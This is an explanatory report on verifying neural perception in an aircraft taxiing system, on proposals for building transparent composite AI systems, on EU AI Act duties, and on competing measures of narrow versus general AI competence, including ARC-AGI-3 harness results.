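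The researchers state that these probabilities assume representative test images and unchanging conditions. The model also treats each photograph as independent of the last, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Photographs taken moments apart in the same glare would probably be rejected together, which could make stops much more common in practice.

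### Bright and dark taxiways

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues, including three researchers from the earlier study, measured how much the answer depends on the light. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet judged the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. The next table gives the highest probability of an error over 40 steps for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead.

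| Light in the first 20 steps | Light in the next 20 steps | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the true figure for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for the dark. An engineer with only the pooled images would have seen no sign of this. The percentages apply to a simplified model of the aircraft and its controller, so they don't predict how often Boeing's aircraft would leave the line.

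Watson and colleagues also chain stretches of taxiing together, so that each stretch's guarantee serves as the next one's assumption. They look for a condition on where the aircraft probably is, such that any stretch starting under that condition fails with probability at most ε and otherwise ends under the same condition. A run of k stretches then fails with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

If ε were 1%, the bound for 50 stretches would be 39.5%. It would hold for every order of bright and dark stretches, so nobody would have to predict when clouds will arrive. But it would cover only the conditions for which somebody had supplied images, so covering fog would require images of fog.

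Noise in the images matters too. In a separate test in *SAVER* (2024), the aircraft started 5 metres from the line and taxied 100 metres with random noise added to every pixel. The system could not achieve a 90% likelihood of bringing the aircraft within 1 metre of the line.

### A guarantee that holds for any network

Error rates can give only a probability. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, looked for a firmer guarantee by supposing at first that TaxiNet's estimates could be arbitrarily wrong. They took these steps:

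1. They checked that the controller and the aircraft would be safe if every estimate were correct.
2. They let the estimates take any value and marked every state in which the aircraft was off the taxiway or had turned too far.
3. They worked backwards from those states to find the sequences of estimates that could lead there.
4. They excluded these sequences. The ones that remained formed the weakest assumption.

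In the coarsest version, with three positions and three headings, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 303 possible estimates, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds. TaxiNet's size did not affect these figures, because the calculation did not use the network's internals.

The assumption allows many mistakes. For example, when the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and pointing more than 11.7 degrees to the right, TaxiNet may wrongly place it near the centre or wrongly report that it is pointing straight ahead, but not both at once. After either mistake alone, the controller still gives the safe command, which is to turn left.

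This gives TaxiNet a partial specification, which learned components usually lack. The specification comes from working backwards from the requirements for the whole aircraft, which people could write down in metres and degrees. The method would not help with the image captioner, because nobody has an equally exact statement of what makes a whole caption acceptable.

Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that any network that meets the assumption keeps the modelled aircraft safe. They could not prove that TaxiNet meets it, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather exactly. They therefore turned the assumption into a monitor that checks each estimate and stops the system at the first one that violates it.

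The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position. It doesn't need it in the model, because the aircraft starts from a known position and each command moves it by an exact amount. After a right turn from the centre line, for example, the monitor accepts only estimates that lead to a left turn. A real aircraft might skid or drift in the wind, and the monitor's rules would then no longer match the aircraft's position.

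The guarantee also means that some journeys are interrupted. The probability that TaxiNet breaks the assumption approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, although it rises much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. On a long enough run, the system is almost certain to stop. This is usually acceptable for an aircraft on the ground but not for one in flight.

### Checking the assumption in a new place

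Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, see a fundamental gap between such proofs and the question of whether their assumptions hold where people use the system. To address it, they replace each error rate with a range and prove that a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β for any rates within the ranges. They then collect data in the new place and compute the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rates there fall within those ranges. With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, an engineer could say with 80% confidence that at least 95% of runs there will be safe.

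In tests on an artificial navigation task and a simulated hill-climbing car, the method reliably distinguished familiar surroundings from changed ones. Someone still has to collect the new data, and conditions can change again afterwards.

Researchers still use the taxiing system to compare methods. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes it but describes another benchmark, camera-based emergency braking, as the one that remains open.

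### Keeping the unexplained parts small

Guards and monitors can be added to an existing network. In February 2023, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed instead to build general systems from simpler ones that reason much as people do, an approach it called *Cognitive Emulation*. Such a system would play chess well for the same reasons a person does.

Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean computation that works without anybody knowing how, which includes most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Builders would still need some Magic, but would use as little as possible and mark every place they used it. Conjecture compares this to Rust, a programming language that prevents unsafe access to memory by default. Programmers can give up that protection only in sections marked "unsafe", so anyone investigating a memory error knows where to look first.

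The comparison with Rust's unsafe sections is limited because Rust's compiler checks the code outside them, while no program can check in general that a chain of reasoning is sound. A mistake in an unsafe section can also corrupt data anywhere in the program, so marking the section helps trace faults but doesn't limit the damage. In a composite made mostly of neural networks, nearly every component would need the mark.

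Conjecture expected the bound to come from keeping systems within the range of human abilities. People have long experience of human workers, and existing laws assume human limits. As a test, replacing the people in an organisation with these systems should not greatly change its behaviour. The company accepted that this would be a slower route to general AI than training ever larger networks.

One commenter objected that people don't know how to build safe organisations either, citing companies whose leaders race each other to build AI, and AI safety organisations that join the race or hand their work to others with few controls. The proposal partly supports this objection, because it withholds technical details on the grounds that most other developers are racing. The commenter also doubted that anyone could copy the reasons for human safety without first understanding them.

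The proposal already stated that humans are not inherently safe, and it relied on people's familiarity with how humans behave. This is only a partial answer, because that familiarity comes from individuals who work at human speed and can't be copied. A thousand identical workers who never sleep would be a new kind of organisation, even if each one reasoned like a person.

By July 2023, Conjecture was offering the programme as a product, and its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) invited readers to request a demonstration. It described models trained for specific tasks, explicit workflows that users could read and edit, and a person who could intervene. It also guaranteed what a system would do and why. Neither text reports a test or describes a design in enough detail for others to check these guarantees.

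### Checkpoints between components

Software architects have proposed putting the limits at the connections between components. In Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, these checkpoints have the name *symbolic seams*. A seam receives a message in a declared format, checks it against a numbered version of the rules, and passes it on with a record of the check. The proposal makes four commitments:

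- Components exchange *typed boundary objects*, messages with declared fields and permitted values that people can inspect.
- The rules are separate from the networks, so builders can change them or restore an old version without retraining.
- Each seam produces a *decision trace*, which records the version of the rules and the evidence used.
- A change behind a seam has a limited effect elsewhere unless the seam's own contract changes.

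Their example is an office assistant that answers questions and starts workflows. Suppose the company starts requiring a manager to approve every purchase above 1,000 euros. If the old rule is part of a model's training, the builders may have to retrain the model and test everything again. If the rule is scattered through written instructions, they have to find and edit each copy. If the rule is enforced at a seam, they publish a new version of the rules and repeat the tests at that seam.

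The interface then limits what the model can do, since an order for 1,200 euros can't pass without approval, whatever the model does. But the limit applies only to what the message contains. If a network misreads a 12,000-euro invoice as 120 euros, the order passes, and the trace correctly records that it followed the rules.

The fourth commitment is harder to keep. In the captioner, correcting the word list for the teddy bear photograph made the caption worse, although both lists had the same format and permitted scores. Schuler and colleagues want contracts for learned components to include statistical properties too, such as how often a stated confidence is correct. Checking such properties at a seam requires many messages, so the check might not catch a single harmful one.

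The meaning of a message can also change while its format stays the same. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient if the interface doesn't preserve the meaning they depend on. In the translation game, an interface that accepted any English noun would have accepted "punk" as well as "child".

Nobody has tested the proposal in the form that Schuler and colleagues present. They report no implementation or experiment, and they list how to write checkable contracts for components with random outputs as an open problem. They also concede that training everything together can improve performance, because it exploits the entanglement that seams are supposed to confine.

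An earlier proposal, *Composable Building Blocks for Controllable and Transparent Interactive AI Systems* (Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken, 2025), did lead to a prototype. It represents a system as a sequence of blocks that users can inspect and control. The prototype predicts heart disease by combining a logistic regression, a decision tree and a neural network. One block rejects unsuitable inputs before they reach the models, another shows how the program combines the three predictions, and a final block can override a harmful decision. Other blocks display standard explanations, such as how much each input contributed to a prediction. A programming interface gives a language model the same information that a human user can get.

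The overriding block could limit what the system does even if nobody understands the models. For example, it could refer every patient who reports chest pain to a doctor, whatever the three models predict. The diagram offers less assurance, because the developers choose which parts of the program to show and how to present them. Vanbrabant and colleagues report no user study and no measurements, so they have shown that such an interface can be built, but not that it helps anyone find a fault or control the system better.

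### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The probable cause was that the landing legs sent brief false signals as they unfolded, which engineers knew such legs could do. The software would then have treated these signals as a landing, as specified in its requirements, and shut down the engines too early.

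In assume-guarantee terms, the software relied on the assumption that the signals came only from contact with the ground, which the legs didn't guarantee. The rule would have exposed the problem if somebody had stated this assumption and checked it against the legs. Leveson's method helps engineers find such assumptions by starting from possible accidents instead of components. For each command, they ask how harm could result if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too late or too soon.

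For the taxiing aircraft, someone might notice that a left turn back to the centre line is dangerous when another aircraft is in the way. The two properties that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied concern only the aircraft's position and heading, so a system could satisfy both and still cause a collision. The proof is correct for the properties it covers, but a proven limit protects people only from the hazards somebody thought to include.

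Leveson also counts operators, managers and regulators as parts of the system. In Tempe, Uber's software suppressed its own braking for one second and relied on an employee to brake during that time. No analysis of the networks alone could have shown that the employee would do so.

### What the law requires people to record

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires *high-risk* AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit decisions, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor how it works in use. Other articles require the companies that supply or use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

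These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts. Cars and aircraft come under separate legislation, so Article 12 would not apply directly to a driverless taxi or to the taxiing system.

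Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. This is mainly what this report calls provenance, and it may be incomplete, because the article doesn't expressly require a record of every message between components. A company could log a system's inputs and final decisions and still be unable to tell which component made a mistake. Even full records often don't identify the component at fault, as the tests on teams of language models showed.

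The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces from a camera with those in a database. Their logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. After a false match, an investigator could use these records to find the photograph and the people who confirmed the match, but would still not know why the network matched the two faces.

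## Measures that separate narrow from general competence

Engineers could work out limits for the aircraft network TaxiNet because it has one narrow job, and they could state in metres and degrees what that job requires. Nobody can do the same for a component that may receive any task at all, so it matters whether a component is narrow. The working definitions of narrow and general competence are too loose to settle this in every case. Researchers and legislators have proposed more exact ones, and five systems help to compare them:

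- a chess engine that beats every human player
- a speech transcriber that turns recordings into text
- a language model that answers written questions of all kinds
- a thousand narrow networks, each excellent at its own task, behind a router that picks the right one
- a giant lookup table that stores a good answer to every possible message up to some length

Most people would call the chess engine and the transcriber narrow and the language model general, but the thousand networks and the lookup table are harder to classify.

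### Counting tasks

The simplest measure is a system's average score over a list of tasks. A specialist that scores 100% on five tasks out of ten and 0% on the rest averages 50%, so it looks less general than an all-rounder that scores 60% on all ten. But this ranking depends on which tasks someone chose for the list, and a different choice could reverse it.

| List of tasks | Specialist | All-rounder |
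|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 50% | 60% |
| Fifteen, after splitting each of the specialist's five in two | 66.7% | 60% |
| Six, after merging the specialist's five into one | 16.7% | 60% |

The number of tasks a system can do depends on how the tasks are divided, so the count can change even when the system doesn't. Translation from five languages can reasonably count as one task or five, and transcription in 100 languages as one or a hundred. Somebody could split chess into openings, endgames and puzzles until a chess engine did well on most of the tasks listed.

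Counting successes instead of averaging scores also requires choosing a pass mark. With a pass mark of 50%, the all-rounder passes ten tasks and the specialist five, but with a pass mark of 70%, the all-rounder passes none.

Every average of this kind has the form w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where sᵢ is the score on task i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Splitting a task into equally weighted parts increases its share of the total. The specialist's average is the combined weight of the tasks it can do, so the specialist beats the all-rounder whenever those tasks carry more than 60% of the weight. Because the weights can decide which system scores higher, a measure is convincing only if there is a reason for its weights.

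### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed weights that don't depend on anyone's list. They start with environments, which can be games, puzzles or jobs. At each step, the environment sends the system an observation and a reward, and the system replies with an action. The total reward can't exceed 1. If V(π, μ) is the total that system π can expect in environment μ, its *universal intelligence* is

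Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest such program, so each additional bit halves an environment's weight.

The weights favor simple explanations. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. A system that assumes the simpler rule scores higher under these weights, because environments with simple rules count for more.

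If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, chess has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and playing it perfectly adds at most that much to a system's score. A thousand specialists in equally complex environments would together add about 10⁻²⁹⁸. A crude learner that only records which action has earned the most reward after each observation might gain an extra 0.1 of reward in some 20-bit environment, adding about 10⁻⁷ to its score. Legg and Hutter accordingly rank a learner of this kind above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

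The transcriber does no better than the chess engine. A language model would probably score much higher than either, because it can pick up many simple patterns from a short history of actions and rewards. Nobody can calculate how much higher, since no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the score by testing a system on a large sample of generated environments and replacing K with a measure that also accounts for running time.

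The weights also depend on the *reference machine*, the computer for which one writes the shortest programs. One can modify any such machine so that it produces chess when it reads a single 1, and otherwise drops an initial 0 and runs the rest of the program as before. Chess now has a weight of ½, and every other environment's weight falls by half. Since the original weights add to at most 1, all the other environments together now carry at most ½. A chess engine that wins every game therefore scores at least ½, and a system that always loses at chess can't score higher than that, however well it does everything else.

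Nobody would choose this machine in good faith. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly capable systems, but they admit they have no elegant way to single one out. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice as "highly nontrivial" and treats their measure as one of a family that allows any non-negative weights. An average over a list of tasks belongs to the same family.

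### The lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a conversation by looking up each reply in a table. He argued that it would pass as intelligent without having any real intelligence. The table is logically possible but too large to build. An alphabet of 30 characters allows more than 10⁷³⁸ messages of 500 characters, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

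Any measure based only on behaviour gives the table the same score as a system that produces the same answers. Legg and Hutter accept this. They count the table as highly intelligent if it really succeeds in a wide range of environments, because they care about how well something works, not how it works. They mention one proposal that would exclude the table from conversational tests by also requiring a compressed representation of the subject.

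The lookup table would be close to ideal for tracing answers. Anyone could find the entry behind a reply, and someone with unlimited time could check every entry for harmful content. A system can therefore behave with any degree of generality and still have a mechanism that can be described in one sentence. However, the entries would not explain why the answers are good, because whatever produced the table would have worked out those answers beforehand.

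### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Some critics have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. These theorems show that every method of learning or search does equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally.

Suppose a rule labels each of three inputs yes or no, so there are eight possible rules. A learner sees the labels of two inputs and has to predict the third. Exactly two rules fit any pair of labels it sees, and they disagree about the third. If all eight rules are equally likely, every learner is right half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of the obvious pattern.

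The result no longer holds when some rules are more likely than others. If the first two labels are both yes, and "always yes" is four times as likely as "yes, yes, no", a learner that predicts yes for the third label will be right 80% of the time. Legg and Hutter replied to the critics that their measure gives simple environments more weight, so the theorems don't apply to it. They accepted that a related theorem might limit every computable system, but they knew of none.

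The theorems rule out a measure of learning that makes no assumption about which problems matter, because all learners tie when every logically possible problem counts equally. A list of tasks chosen by people doesn't weight all possible problems equally, since people mostly choose problems with some pattern to find. On such a list, one system can be more general than another.

### Capability and generality as separate numbers

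A single weighted sum mixes how much a system can do with how evenly it does it. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separate the two by sorting tasks by difficulty. Let f(t) be a system's expected success on task t, between 0 and 1, and h(t) the task's difficulty. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) gives their *agent characteristic curve* as

ψ(h) = E[ f(t) | h(t) = h ],

the system's average success on tasks of difficulty h. The area under this curve measures *capability*. For generality, *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) uses the standard deviation of the system's results among tasks of the same difficulty. The smaller this spread, the higher the generality, which becomes infinite when there is no spread at all.

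The next table applies this to four imaginary systems, with tasks distributed evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. Generality here is 1 divided by the spread.

| System | Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 50% | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Does half the tasks at every difficulty and never the others | 50% | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
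| Does everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder | 20% | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| Does one task in 1,000 at every difficulty | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 32 |

The top two systems solve the same number of tasks, so a plain average can't distinguish them. The one that fails only when tasks get hard is more general than the one that fails at easy tasks outside its speciality. The system that solves tasks only up to difficulty 2 is as general as the one that solves them up to difficulty 5, but less capable.

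The bottom row describes something like a chess engine, and its generality of 32 is far too high. It fails at almost everything, so its results have little spread, and low spread gives a high score. A program that never solved anything would have infinite generality. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing systems of similar capability.

The spread also depends on how many times researchers test each task. If the all-rounder has a 60% chance of passing each task, its spread is close to 0 when they test each task many times, but 0.49 when they test each task once and record a pass or a fail. With only one test per task, the all-rounder looks almost exactly like a specialist.

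This measure still depends on the list of tasks. Adding copies of the specialist's tasks to the list until it passes 90% at every difficulty would raise its generality from 2 to 3.3. The measure also depends on how difficulty is defined. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers is hard for people and trivial for a calculator, whereas following a joke is easy for most people and was very hard for programs for a long time, so nearly every machine will look uneven on a scale based on human effort.

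### Efficiency at learning something new

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that we should measure how efficiently a system acquires skills rather than how skilled it is, since developers can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Roughly, a system scores higher if it reaches a given level of skill with less built-in knowledge and less experience, and if the tasks differ more from its training.

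That difference has a formula, called *generalisation difficulty*:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol).

Sol is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test, and TrainSol is the shortest that performs optimally on the training situations. H(Sol) is the length of Sol, and H(Sol | TrainSol) is the number of bits needed to get from TrainSol to Sol. If Sol is 1,000 bits long and TrainSol supplies all but 200 of them, GD is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the test only repeats the training situations, GD is 0.

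Suppose the shapes in every training puzzle are red. The shortest program for solving these puzzles ignores colour. If the test requires sorting shapes by colour, that ability has to come from somewhere other than this program. Chollet notes that the shortest program for past tasks discards whatever those tasks didn't require, even if it would have been useful later. A program that is also prepared for unexpected tasks has to be longer.

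The lookup table scores zero on this measure, however good its answers, because it had them all at the start and never acquires a skill. The thousand networks also score badly, because they can't learn task 1,001 unless somebody trains another network. A chess engine that needed millions of games and a transcriber trained on years of recorded speech have each used a great deal of experience to learn one skill.

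The language model is the disputed case. It can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which looks efficient, but it learned to do so from an enormous amount of text. Its score depends on how much of that text counts as experience of the new task. The score also depends on the chosen range of tasks and required skill, and on the lengths of the shortest programs, which nobody can compute exactly. People can therefore disagree about any real system, although the measure clearly excludes the lookup table.

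### Using people as the yardstick

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more practical approach, a grid called *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). It has five levels of performance: emerging (about the level of an unskilled person), competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), expert (at least the 90th), virtuoso (at least the 99th) and superhuman. Separate columns cover narrow and general systems. A strong chess engine is superhuman and narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 counted as emerging and general.

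The grid has no category between its two columns. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats generality as a matter of degree and divides it into five steps. The fourth is success across the majority of human cognitive domains, and the fifth is success at every cognitive task in all of them. The thousand networks can be placed on this scale, but their place depends on how many domains a thousand tasks cover, which depends on how one divides domains.

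*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult's thinking. It takes its domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists widely use to sort human abilities into broad groups based on the results of mental tests. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) lists the ten domains, each worth 10 points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

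OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60%. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its score doesn't measure current systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the 2025 profile as jagged, with high scores for knowledge and severe weakness in storing long-term memories. It also points out that the definition leaves unclear whether success with a carefully written prompt is enough.

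Reynolds objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories still earns 9 points for its speed, although one may doubt that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this by varying how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. It combines the domain scores with an exponent p:

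AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of the exponent p penalise weak domains more heavily. Comparing the specialist with the all-rounder shows how much the choice of p matters.

| Exponent p | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| ½ | 25% | 60% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 60% |

The strictest measure of generality is a system's score in its weakest domain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) comes close to this measure, using people as the standard of generality. It compares a system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties and checks, for example, whether the system beats the median person on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would pass this test. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on the others, so the true share is higher, but a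 great many people would still fail.

Tests designed for people also assume that a small sample of tasks is enough, because a person who does well on an intelligence test can usually do much else. This assumption can fail for a composite system. Legg and Hutter point out that a machine could get a respectable score using separate programs for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies, yet be nearly useless outside the test. The thousand networks could do the same if there were one for each kind of test question. High scores across tasks are stronger evidence of generality if the builders didn't know in advance what the test would contain.

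### The legal definition

The EU AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models that don't apply to narrow ones, so it has to distinguish between them. Article 3(63) defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

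*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that the Act does not define "significant generality." ESM3 generates proteins and can do many different things with them, but the Act doesn't specify whether breadth within a single field is enough. The task-splitting problem therefore also arises in applying the law.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a test that is easier to apply. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or FLOP (single arithmetic steps), and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives language special importance because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It acknowledges that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality.

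The threshold is roughly the computation used to train a model with a billion weights. For many language models, training computation is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. Another has 600 million weights but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold.

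Computation and output type don't settle the matter, however. A model that passes the test but has only a narrow range of abilities is not general-purpose, and a model that fails it may still be. The guidelines work through several models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold:

| What builders trained the model for | Passes the test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
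| Transcribing speech | Yes, it generates text | No, if it can only do this |
| Music with lyrics, from text prompts | Yes, it generates speech | No, if it can only do this |
| Chess or video games | No | No, if it can only do this |
| Modelling the weather | No | No, if it can only do this |

The classification depends mostly on the condition "if it can only do this". Since narrow training can have broad effects, a model trained for one purpose may not meet it. The Commission says that it isn't feasible to list the capabilities a model must have, and leaves the decision to judgement in each case. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

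The definition doesn't directly settle whether the thousand networks count as one model or a thousand. It applies to AI models, which European guidance quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats as components of AI systems that also need other parts, such as a user interface. If each network took 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, all of them would fall below the threshold as separate narrow models, but together, as one model with routed experts, they would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would exceed the separate limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* and imposes further duties.

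When developers merge the weights of several models, the guidelines require them to count the computation used to produce all of those weights toward the merged model's total. Merging four separately trained models of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning, by contrast, rarely creates new duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation.

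The lookup table needs no training computation, so it fails the Commission's test. It could still qualify through the exception for unusually general models if a court accepted a table as an AI model.

### One model, two scores

All these measures assume that we know where the system ends. This boundary can matter a lot, as it does in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The games require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, and people can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs, which makes it a practical measure related to Chollet's.

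In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores came from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the written notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories, using features OpenAI designed for the model.

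| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did better with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning on the Standard one. The best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

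Some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter harness measures what a customer could get from the model with its own supporting software. One could argue that it is also the fairer comparison with people, since human players also keep their thoughts from one move to the next. But the human players had no notepad, while Astra kept notes even on the Standard harness.

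In a third arrangement, narrow and general competence were even harder to separate, because a general model built its own narrow components during the test. With a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote separate programs for navigating a maze, fighting guards and predicting the movements of patrols. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

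The two main harnesses also differ in what an observer can trace. The notes on the Standard harness are visible, although Astra wrote many of them in its own compact notation, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The Provider Adapter harness produced the higher score, but ARC Prize can't see the reasoning it preserves.

On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. This comparison covers experience gained during the game but not what Astra learned in training, which Chollet's definition also includes. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

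### Which parts can be exact

The next table shows how the five systems fare under each definition.

| Definition | Chess engine | Transcriber | Language model | Thousand networks | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tasks | Low, unless the list splits chess finely | Low, unless each language counts | High on most lists | High if the list matches the networks | Same as the system it copies |
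| Universal intelligence | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Probably much higher | Almost nothing, if all the tasks are complex | Same as the system it copies |
| Generality at equal capability | Low | Low | Depends on the scale of difficulty | Low, if they leave out easy tasks | Same as the system it copies |
| Efficiency at learning | Low | Low | Disputed | Low | None |
| Levels of AGI | Narrow | Narrow | General | Unclear | Same as the system it copies |
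| Ten-domain profile | Very low | Very low | Just under 60% (GPT-5) | High if there is a network for each test | High if it stores the answers |
| EU AI Act | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose | General-purpose, if large enough | One model or a thousand? | Perhaps not a model at all |

If one system does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, it can't rank lower, however the tasks are weighted, split or merged. In this sense, the thousand networks are at least as broad as any one of them, as long as the router makes no mistakes. But most interesting pairs can't be ranked this way. A language model does far more than a chess engine, but the engine plays better chess, so ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give chess.

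All other comparisons of generality are exact only after people fix the tasks and their weights, the standard of success, the boundary of the system and what counts as preparation. Some measures also need a scale of difficulty or a reference group of people. Once these are fixed, "system A is more general than system B" is a factual claim that others can check. Two people who haven't agreed on these choices can accept all the same test results and still disagree about which system is more general.

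Narrowness can sometimes be established more firmly than generality. We can tell from a chess engine's interface, without testing it, that it can output only chess moves and so cannot translate a letter. We can't establish generality this way, and success on the tested tasks is only evidence about the untested ones. If a language model fails to translate a letter in a test, it may still be able to do so with another prompt or harness.

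## Where the breadth of a combined system comes from

A thousand networks, each trained on a different task, would cover a thousand tasks if a router always chose the right one, but few people build combined systems this way. Current agent systems mostly combine general language models that differ in their instructions and tools. Such a system may handle many kinds of task because its components already could before anyone connected them. Its breadth may also come from how it chooses between the components, or from how they work together.

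### Narrow training and narrow competence

A network trained for one task does not necessarily have narrow competence, because what the finished network can do can differ greatly from the task it was trained for. People often call such a component narrow because of its training.

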